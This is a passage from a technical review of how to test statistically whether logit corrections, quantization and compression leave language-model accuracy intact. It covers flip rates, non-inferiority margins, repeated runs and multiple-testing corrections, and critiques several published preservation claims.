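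Harder benchmarks do not always need more items. The typical flip rate in the paper's comparisons was 14.0% on MMLU, 7.7% on GSM8K and 4.8% on GPQA. At a margin of 2 points, a test with these rates needs 2,164 items on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 749 on GPQA, even though GPQA is the hardest of the three. These rates come from compressed models, and a logit correction could cause many more or many fewer flips. A developer should therefore measure the rate in a small trial run on separate problems and choose the test size using a somewhat higher rate.

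Output-layer corrections can be tested with fewer items. Under greedy decoding, the developer can reuse every base-model answer in which the correction would not change a token. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed the share of answers with at least one changed token. If that share is 2%, about 1,200 items are enough for a 1-point margin. Generating every answer twice would remove this limit, because rounding differences would add flips.

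### What quantized models show

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show what a test with more than 20,000 items can detect. Their experiments cover quantized models, not logit corrections, but the statistics apply to any pair of models. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks. For Llama-3.3 70B, they dropped one benchmark because of a scoring fault, leaving 20,282 items.

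They first made four changes to the 8B model's set-up that should not affect its results: running it again, using different software, using one processor instead of eight, and using another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items still flipped, but overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, and none of the tests indicated a loss.

They then tested quantized versions with McNemar's test in its exact, one-sided form, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and looks only for losses. The last column here adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed loss:

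| Version | Flips | Observed loss | p-value | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, simple rerun | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 | 0.1 points |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 | 0.3 points |
| 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 | 1.1 points |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points | below 0.00001 | 2.1 points |
| 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 | 0.5 points |

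The tests detected losses that many papers would treat as negligible. The 0.79-point loss is beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence for the 0.29-point loss is weaker because it came from one of four quantized versions of the 70B model, and a simple correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

Kübler and colleagues designed their test to detect degradation. It assumes that the models are equal, and a significant result is evidence that the quantized one is worse. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, so the same data can fail the first test and pass the second, as they do for the 70B model. There is some evidence of a loss, but the loss is almost certainly smaller than 1 point. The 8B model with 8-bit attention passes with a 2-point margin but not with a 1-point margin. For the 8-bit floating-point version, the upper limit of 0.3 points on the loss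 comes close to showing that it lost nothing, but the p-value of 0.60 does not. A limit that low depends on having 25,282 items.

Anyone who claims that a correction preserves reasoning should report both the degradation test and the upper limit on harm. The test shows whether the data contain evidence of harm, and the limit shows how much harm the data can't rule out.

### Are flips damage or noise?

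Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a sign that the model has changed in ways users will notice. In their tests of quantized models, accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, between 12% and 30% of answers flipped under two quantization methods. Models with many flips also wrote worse answers in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4.

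Gains and losses often cancel out because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. For Llama2-70B on MMLU, the best option led the second-best by an average of 76 percentage points when the answer was right and 43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but enough did to offset most of the losses.

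Kübler and colleagues reply that harmless changes also cause flips, as their four set-up changes showed. They think a fixed limit such as 5% would give false alarms. The two 8-bit versions of the 8B model support this, because their flip rates were almost the same (8.7% and 9.0%) but only one of them lost accuracy. The researchers also point out that nobody knows how many flips a harmless change should cause, so a test of the flip rate has no natural null hypothesis, whereas a test of losses among the flips can assume that half of them are losses.

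Numerical noise can explain only part of the flips, though. The 8.7% rate is about three times the highest rate that any of the harmless changes produced, so the 8-bit floating-point version did behave differently from the original, even though it was no less accurate. Whether this matters depends on what "preserved" means. Flips matter to a claim about average accuracy mainly because they increase the standard error. But if the claim is that the model still answers the same questions correctly, every loss counts against it, however many gains there are. The fairest summary reports losses and gains separately, alongside the flip rate between two runs of the base model.

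That last figure is essential when the model samples its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model twice at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 mathematics and programming tasks. On 9 of the tasks, one run was right and the other wrong. Sampling alone therefore produced a flip rate of 22.5%, so the same rate in a corrected model would not be evidence of damage.

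### Repeated runs

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, two independent attempts get different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for a problem that the model solves half the time. Problems near the limit of a model's ability are the most sensitive to a loss, but they are also the noisiest. Suppose a developer keeps 500 problems with solve rates spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and runs each problem once with the correction and once without. Even if the correction has no effect, 44% of the problems will get different results in the two runs, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy will be 3.0 points.

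More runs per problem reduce this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for $K$ runs of each model on $N$ problems:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each model's score on a single problem across repeated runs, averaged over problems. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the correction's true effect varies between problems. In the 500-problem example, running each model 16 times cuts the standard error from 3.0 points to about 0.7 if the correction affects all problems equally.

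Extra runs per problem do not reduce $\omega$. If a correction's effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with 30 problems has a standard error of at least 1.8 points, even with a thousand runs per problem. Such a test could support a precise claim about those 30 problems but not about competition mathematics in general. Counting 30 problems with 64 runs each as 1,920 items would make the result look far more precise than it is. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research, where students measure a million data packets from a single simulation and treat them as a million experiments.

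Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, answers to the same problem usually varied more than results across problems, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, an unpaired comparison of single runs typically needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

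Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise with less compute, because it changes the system under test and can increase the remaining noise. For example, a model's chance of a correct answer on a true-or-false test might vary evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. Repeated answers no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, and more runs can't reduce it. A developer who deploys with sampling should test at the same temperature.

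### Greedy decoding is not noise-free

Rounding differences can change a model's output even in a single greedy run. Du and colleagues found that 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, gave different greedy outputs in two 16-bit number formats. Yuan and colleagues, who reported the 9-point standard deviation on AIME, found that more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to MATH500 differed at some point in the text when the hardware settings changed, using the less precise 16-bit format. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% did.

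Developers often test the base model and the corrected model at different times, on different machines or with different batch sizes. Any of these differences can shift a reasoning model's score by more than the margin used in a preservation claim. Base scores copied from another team's paper carry the same risk.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling with several runs or, for a single greedy run, using 32-bit arithmetic. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time, so they offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than the full version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

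When a model's answers are sampled, its accuracy should be averaged over enough runs to give a stable result. For the same reasoning model on AIME, the standard deviation of average accuracy across six hardware settings was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that changing only the seed moved scores on the 30 AIME problems by up to 15%.

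A useful check is to run the base model twice under the conditions of the main test. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so a clear gap suggests a fault in the evaluation. Kaplan's version also included a form of speculative decoding that in theory leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, and the check exposed two programming errors during development.

Scoring can introduce much larger errors than hardware. In a small experiment in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changing the rule that extracts the final answer moved a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. A correction that alters formatting could change how often such a rule works, so the developer should choose the rule before testing and check by hand some of the answers that flip between correct and incorrect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language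 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Item counts from the simple formula are therefore better treated as minimums.

### Pooling benchmarks or hunting for the worst one

Few reasoning benchmarks contain 5,600 items, so a developer who wants a 1-point margin will often need to combine several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to test for a loss across them.

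The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks, as if they were one large benchmark. It works best when a correction does a little harm everywhere. But large benchmarks dominate the result, and MMLU-Pro alone supplies nearly half of the 25,282 items. A 10-point loss on a benchmark of 250 items would lower the pooled score by only 0.1 points.

The max-drop test finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss, then simulates how often chance alone would produce a worst result at least that extreme. The simulation is necessary because the worst of several benchmarks can show a drop even when there is no true loss. With ten benchmarks of 500 items each, a flip rate of 9% and no true loss, the largest observed drop averages about 2 points.

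Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two. The choice of test can change the conclusion. For one version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, the pooled loss was 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.21. The max-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013, which suggests that the harm was concentrated in one or a few benchmarks. But this was one of six quantized versions of that model, so the result may still be due to chance.

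Pooling is riskier for reasoning than these small differences suggest. Kaplan also tested a speed-up that skips some of a model's layers. On a 7-point quality scale, it lowered scores by 0.7 points on English prose but by 2.5 points on multi-step mathematics, where the number of correct solutions fell from 19 of 27 to 6. An average dominated by prose would have hidden most of the loss in mathematics. A developer can pool several mathematics tests to support a claim about mathematics, but a general claim about reasoning needs a result for each kind of task.

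Treating related items as independent can make a score's standard error too small. MGSM presents the same 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language is likely to fail it in others. For one model's score, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 when grouping the translations of each problem.

To save computation, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the base 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items at a low temperature, and removing the items whose result never changed cut the test almost in half. The remaining items still contained 86% of the flips that 4-bit weights caused. A non-inferiority margin has to grow in proportion, because a 1-point loss on the full benchmark becomes nearly 2 points on the smaller one. A random selection of the stable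 items should also be kept, because a banned word can break even an easy problem.

### Correcting for many tests

Even if an output-layer correction is harmless, 20 tests for a loss at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

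These remedies protect against claiming an effect that isn't there. But they give a developer who hopes to find no effect an incentive to run more tests, because each added test makes a real loss harder to detect. On 1,000 items with a 9% flip rate, a drop of 1.6 points is significant if the developer runs one test. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the drop has to reach 2.7 points. Adding irrelevant benchmarks could therefore make a harmful output-layer correction look safe, so the degradation results should include uncorrected p-values too. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* leaves equivalence tests out of its Holm–Bonferroni correction, on the grounds that the correction would be lenient in the wrong direction.

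If a developer claims that the loss is below the margin on all six benchmarks, the non-inferiority tests need no adjustment for multiple testing, because every test has to pass and adding tests only makes that harder. But power drops quickly as benchmarks are added. If a harmless output-layer correction has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it will pass all six only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 1.9 times as many items per benchmark, or roughly 10,600 at a 9% flip rate and a 1-point margin.

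If passing any one test is enough, running more tests raises the chance of a false claim of no loss. Suppose a developer tries ten correction strengths, each with a true loss exactly equal to the margin, and reports whichever one passes. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is up to 40% if the tests are independent. Choosing the strength on separate problems removes this added risk. Otherwise, each test must use a 0.5% significance level, which again takes about 1.9 times as many items.

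## How well do published preservation claims hold up?

Published claims that a logit correction preserves other abilities hold up only in a narrow form, because the tests leave out long reasoning. The most detailed evidence comes from Kishore's *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, which reports identical scores with and without a correction on two benchmarks. That correction is a trained module, so it is closely related to the training-free methods but is not one of them. The evidence for training-free methods is weaker, and one paper that concludes reasoning stays intact did not test it.

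### A correction that left benchmark scores unchanged

Kishore attached the module to Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model with 4.65 billion text parameters. The module takes the 1,536 numbers in the model's last internal state, compresses them to 128, and expands those into one adjustment for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. Kishore first trained it to produce correct answers, then to prefer each correct answer to a wrong one from the base model. The training data consisted of 83,400 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions, arithmetic problems and questions with an unstated goal.

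The target was a 60-question exam on the same subjects, plus 120 reworded versions of its questions. Four other tests checked for side effects, including a set of eight questions called car-wash and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Test | Base model | With the module | With a LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 7 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
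| Reworded exam | not measured | 52 of 120 | 93 of 120 |
| MMLU | 125 of 200 | 125 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| BoolQ | 144 of 200 | 144 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Car-wash | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| HellaSwag | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | not reported |

The paper's abstract lists LoRA's losses as 30 to 75 points, which leaves out the 17-point loss on BoolQ, but the results section gives the full range. Kishore claims no degradation on the three working benchmarks but explicitly does not claim that every ability survives.

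### What the equal scores can support

The paper reports total scores but not how many answers changed. Answers often change between right and wrong even when the total stays the same. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression, but 128 of those 145 included such changes. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 others went from wrong to right.

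However, the scores tied exactly on both MMLU and BoolQ, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single tie. If the module had switched 9% of answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the scores would tie on one 200-question test about 9% of the time and on both less than 1% of the time. The module probably changed few answers on these tests, perhaps none.

The MMLU and BoolQ results are reasonable evidence about short-answer questions. Across all 400 questions, the upper limit on the loss is about 2.5 points at a flip rate of 9%, and below 1 point if no answers flipped. Car-wash adds almost no evidence, because even if the module changed none of its eight answers, it could cause losses on up to 31% of similar questions.

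The evidence is much weaker for long answers. Suppose each of the 400 answers depended on one token, and the module changed none of those tokens. The true rate of changed tokens could still be as high as 0.75%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 78% of 200-token solutions would contain at least one changed token. Many of those changes would be harmless, but we can't tell how many from the short-answer scores. Kishore reports no mathematics or programming test in which the model writes out a long solution.

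Another result in the paper suggests that the MMLU questions may be insensitive to the module's effects. With a second version of the module, which had twice the internal width and four times as much preference training, the model answered only 21 exam questions correctly. Its MMLU score was also 62.5% (125 out of 200). Two modules with clearly different effects on the exam therefore had no visible effect on the MMLU score. Either both modules had learned not to change answers to such questions, or one-letter answers stay unchanged too easily to reveal an effect. Measuring the activation rate on longer answers would help distinguish these explanations.

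Slow generation may have discouraged longer tests. Kishore's set-up took about one second per token on a laptop-class chip because it reprocessed the whole text at every step. At that rate, 200 solutions of 200 tokens each would take at least 11 hours per model. Kishore says the module needs the internal state of the full text, but its formula uses only the state at the current position to choose the next token. Ordinary caching, which stores earlier computations for reuse, should therefore work and make longer tests practical.

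On HellaSwag, both models scored zero because the scoring program expected a single letter and they wrote whole sentences. Equal scores from a broken test like this can look like preservation, but Kishore reports the fault and draws no conclusion from the result. The same fault could affect the LoRA comparison. If a similar program scored the MMLU answers, some of LoRA's loss may come from answers in the wrong format, since the LoRA model had been trained to write answers out. The paper doesn't separate unreadable replies from wrong ones.

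### Did the module correct 53.3% of errors?

Kishore writes that the module corrects 53.3% of the base model's errors, but that is the module's exam score, 32 out of 60. The base model had answered 7 questions correctly and made 53 errors, so the module's net gain was 25 correct answers. If the module kept all 7 correct answers, it corrected 25 of the 53 errors, or 47.2%. If it lost all 7, it corrected 32, or 60.4%. The true share is in that range, but it can't be 53.3%, because no whole number of corrections out of 53 gives that percentage.

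The same problem affects LoRA's figure of 83.3%. LoRA corrected between 43 and 50 errors, or 81.1% to 94.3%. It leads on the exam under either way of counting. Kishore reports the net gains of 25 and 43 elsewhere in the paper, so the problem is only in how the percentages are labeled.

The exam is also weak evidence about performance on new questions, because all 60 of its prompts appear word for word in the training data. The module's score fell from 53.3% to 43.3% on the reworded prompts, even though most of them only add a phrase such as "Can you answer:" at the beginning or end. Kishore discloses the overlap and describes the two exams as tests of familiar questions and near-duplicates.

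This weakens the claimed trade-off between correcting errors and keeping abilities. A module that has learned particular answers may not affect MMLU performance because MMLU questions don't resemble its training prompts. To correct errors on new questions, a module would have to affect the model's answers to a wider range of prompts, and might then do more harm.

Scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected text, so "120" would pass when the correct answer was 12. Reading the 32 passing answers would show whether this happened.

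### What kept the scores unchanged?

Kishore credits the frozen base model and the KL penalty with the preservation, but LoRA froze the base weights too. The evidence for the penalty comes from the second version of the module, which used a tenth of the penalty weight and scored 21 on the exam instead of 32. Kishore acknowledges in the body of the paper that this version also differed in other ways, but still calls the penalty critical in the abstract.

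In another run, a module with the original width and penalty weight again scored 32 after more than twice as much training in the first stage and four times as much in the second, so longer training is the least likely cause of the drop. The width and the penalty are more likely causes, and a run that changed only the penalty would separate them. The result would still concern correction rather than preservation, because neither version lost any points on MMLU.

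The penalty also measures something different from what it is supposed to protect. Kishore computed it only on the answer tokens in the training pairs, which come mostly from questions that the base model gets wrong, and not on unrelated text. The penalty applied only in the first training stage, so in the second stage only a low learning rate held the module close to the base model.

The description of LoRA's training lists the same data, the same weighting of answer tokens and the same preference objective, but doesn't mention a KL penalty. If LoRA was trained without one, the methods differed both in where the correction acts and in the pressure to stay close to the base model. LoRA with the penalty would be a fairer baseline.

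LoRA also trained for 3,000 steps in the first stage and 600 in the second, compared with 2,000 and 500 for the module. Kishore notes that the extra training could only help LoRA correct errors, which is probably true, but it could also make LoRA forget more. The LoRA adapter had about a fifth as many trainable parameters as the module, and the paper reports only one setting of it. A weaker LoRA that also scored 32 on the exam might have lost much less on MMLU.

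An exploratory variant is the best reason to doubt that a frozen base and a KL penalty are enough to preserve reasoning. It added the correction to the model's internal state at layer 7, so it is an activation method rather than an output-layer correction. After the first training stage, which included the penalty, it answered 4 of 6 MMLU questions correctly. After preference training, it scored 13% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, and answered "B" to every BoolQ question, even though the base weights had not changed. This was a single run and Kishore no longer has the logs, so it suggests a risk but can't reliably show how large that risk is.

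### Four training-free methods

Four training-free papers from the same twelve months differ widely in what they claim:

| Paper | Claim about other abilities | What it tested | Number of items | Strength | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia, October 2025 | Little loss of fluency; no claim that reasoning survives | Share of invalid answers on multiple-choice bias questions | 6,044 | 0.5 to 20 | Free text, filter alone, random correction, prompt |
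| An and colleagues, January 2026 | Reasoning remains intact | Reading level, politeness and toxicity | None on reasoning | 1.5 | Any reasoning test, and so every control on one |
| *RBCorr*, February 2026 | None | Accuracy on the question types it corrects | About 30,600 | Full average subtracted | None needed, since it makes no such claim |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026 | Standard performance largely preserved | Two tests of object hallucination | 500 images for each test | Adaptive, from 0 to 1 | Accurate text with the correction on, constant push, random correction |

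The clearest preservation claim, made by An and colleagues, has the least support. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that their word-count method leaves the model's reasoning intact because it doesn't disturb internal states, which is a form of the frozen-weights argument. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the output had the intended reading level, politeness or toxicity, but they didn't give the steered model any problems to solve.

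The paper's word lists show why such a test is needed. The highest-scoring tokens for simple English include "because", "But" and "not", and those for advanced English include "while", "though" and "however". These words often signal a reason, contrast or negation, so the bias acts at points where reasoning can branch. In the politeness data, "why" and "not" are among the tokens most typical of impolite requests. Steering a model towards politeness would probably add the bonus to other words whenever "not" was a candidate.

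The method also affects numbers. All ten digits are among the 50 tokens most typical of non-toxic text, along with "200" and "201", which probably come from years. At an arithmetic step, most of the model's top candidates may be numbers, and the method gives its bonus to the half of these candidates most typical of the target text. With a bonus of 1.5, a wrong number can overtake the right one if it has more than 22% of the right number's probability. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter, but testing the method on a few hundred math word problems would give a first indication.

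An and colleagues also recorded where the bias changed the top token, and found changes throughout their sample texts. In one sample, a simple-English passage about the Amazon, the bias promoted words including "other" and "also". The passage says that rainforests don't exist only in Africa, then contradicts itself by saying there are others "in other parts of Africa". Judging only the reading level would miss this contradiction. The paper shows no uncorrected version, so the base model might have made the same mistake.

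Xia makes a more modest claim, that debiasing costs little fluency. The evidence is the share of answers that were not one of three allowed letters. The third option was always neutral or unrelated to the question, and the results for that option are less reassuring. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, with the version of the method that targets penalties by meaning:

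| Condition | Stereotyped | Unrelated | Invalid (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, no correction | 61.5% | 1.7% | 0.28% |
| Strength 5 | 23.4% | 7.6% | 0.61% |
| Strength 20 | 16.6% | 23.6% | 2.26% |
| No context | 18.5% | 4.2% | 0.00% |

At a strength of 5, the model chose an unrelated answer on about 130 more of the 2,224 questions. It did so more often than in either uncorrected run, with or without context. An unrelated answer still counts as valid, so the invalid rate does not reflect this sign that the model was matching answers to questions less well.

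Two other results in the paper need checking. In the simpler version of the method, a strength of 1 should reproduce the run without context, apart from the effect of the candidate filter. But the share of stereotyped answers was 31.7% at that strength and 18.5% without context, a gap that different sampling settings could explain. A table comparing datasets at a strength of 5 also lists StereoSet scores of 20.07% and 21.88% for the simpler version. The paper reports the same scores elsewhere for a strength of 1.5, so readers can't tell from the table how the simpler version performs at 5.

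Xia argues for correcting the logits because reasoning is complete by the final layer. This is true, at most, of the reasoning behind a single token. In these tests the model answered with a single letter, so there were no later reasoning steps for the correction to disrupt.

*RBCorr* makes no preservation claim. Its method subtracts the average log-probability of each answer label, estimated from 100 calibration questions. It acts only on the labels, and this narrow scope is a strength. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on bAbI, a reading-comprehension test, rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. On MMLU there was little label preference to remove, and accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.3 points across four subject areas and two versions of the model. *RBCorr* describes accuracy as higher or maintained everywhere, which slightly overstates the results given the small losses on MMLU.

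The same paper was the only one of the four to test whether a correction still works outside the setting it was fitted to. It counted a transfer as successful if the correction kept at least 80% of both its accuracy gain and its bias reduction. The success rate was only 10.4% for transfers to another model or prompt format, and 21.9% for transfers to another dataset. Average accuracy hardly changed when the model or prompt changed, so these transfers usually lost the correction's benefit without greatly reducing accuracy. A company makes this kind of transfer when it fits a bias vector on one kind of prompt and applies it to all requests.

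### "Standard performance" in image-and-text models

The fourth method deals with models that believe a caption over the picture it describes. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, found that such models often favour the correct visual answer in their middle layers and switch to the caption's answer near the end. Their method, CALRD, looks for a confident middle-layer prediction that the final layer has abandoned, then mixes the two layers' logits:

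$$z' = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{middle}}, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\rho)$$

Here $c$ is the middle layer's probability for its top token, and $\rho$ is the final layer's probability for the same token divided by $c$, capped at 1. If the middle layer gives "yellow" 80% and the final layer gives it 20%, then $\rho$ is 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The correction is close to zero when the two layers agree, so it changes the output less than a constant bias would.

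But CALRD's rule doesn't distinguish harmful changes in the model's prediction between layers from useful ones. The middle layers may hold an early guess at a sum that later layers correct, and CALRD would then push the model back towards the guess. Tan and colleagues' experiments show that this risk is more than theoretical. Mixing in earlier layers at every thinking step lowered a text model's score by about 14 points, although their method has no rule like CALRD's for deciding when to intervene.

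Li and colleagues tested standard performance on POPE and CHAIR, using 500 images for each. They rightly compared CALRD with ordinary decoding under the same greedy, beam-search or sampling rule. POPE scores rose by 0.3 to 5.4 points, and 29 of 30 CHAIR figures improved. But both tests measure hallucinated objects, a fault close to the one CALRD was designed to reduce, so they don't show whether the model still reads a chart or solves a geometry problem as well as before. The POPE gains should also be checked against the constant-push control, since a shift towards "Yes" alone can raise POPE scores.

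Li and colleagues wrote an accurate and a misleading description for each of 5,969 questions. They report accuracy with the accurate descriptions only for the uncorrected models, from 38.7% for LLaVA-1.5 to 91.3% for Qwen3-VL. The most useful missing test would repeat this measurement with CALRD switched on. It would need no new data and would show whether the method makes a model rely less on text that is right.

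### How do claims about compressed models compare?

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* provides the only systematic audit of preservation claims among the work discussed here. It covers compression, which is a different intervention from adjusting logits, but developers make the same kind of claim about both.

The audit fixed its rules in July 2026, before computing any verdicts. It searched three groups of sources: papers that introduced compression methods, official model pages, and documentation from companies that supply software for running models. A source qualified if its prose or a table caption used words from a preset list to describe a compressed model as equivalent or nearly equivalent to the original. The search found 17 claims. One was later removed because its recorded quotation had been assembled from a table cell and didn't appear in the source.

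None of the 16 remaining sources had declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the percentage of accuracy recovered. None released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim relied on, though three did so for other tasks.

The audit then checked whether each test was large enough for a 2-point margin. It couldn't assess five of the 16 claims because they gave too little information or used a measure that the method couldn't handle. Ten of the other 11 had enough items across the range of flip rates considered. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, had 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010. Its test would have been large enough if the flip rate was slightly lower than assumed.

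These verdicts should be read with caution. No source reported its flip rate, so the audit used typical rates from similar comparisons. The audit's item requirement is also too low for a two-sided test, so some of the ten claims that passed might fail a stricter requirement. Two separate language-model agents extracted the details, and one person settled their disagreements. The number of claims judged to have too few test items went from 1 to 5 to 4 and back to 1 as the interpretation of the rules changed, and the paper documents each change. The audit doesn't call any claim false, and its 16 sources are too few to estimate how common the problem is in the field.

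The preservation claims for logit corrections share the first fault, since none of the three papers that make one declared a margin. A more basic problem is that these papers lack results on the abilities in dispute, whereas the compression claims mostly relied on enough questions for the margin. Kishore's 400 short-answer questions would give a one-sided test at a 2-point margin the usual 80% power only if no more than about 2.6% of answers flipped. The flip rate may well be that low. The recorded results are public, although the program that produced them is not, and if the files contain individual answers, anyone can count the flips without rerunning the model.
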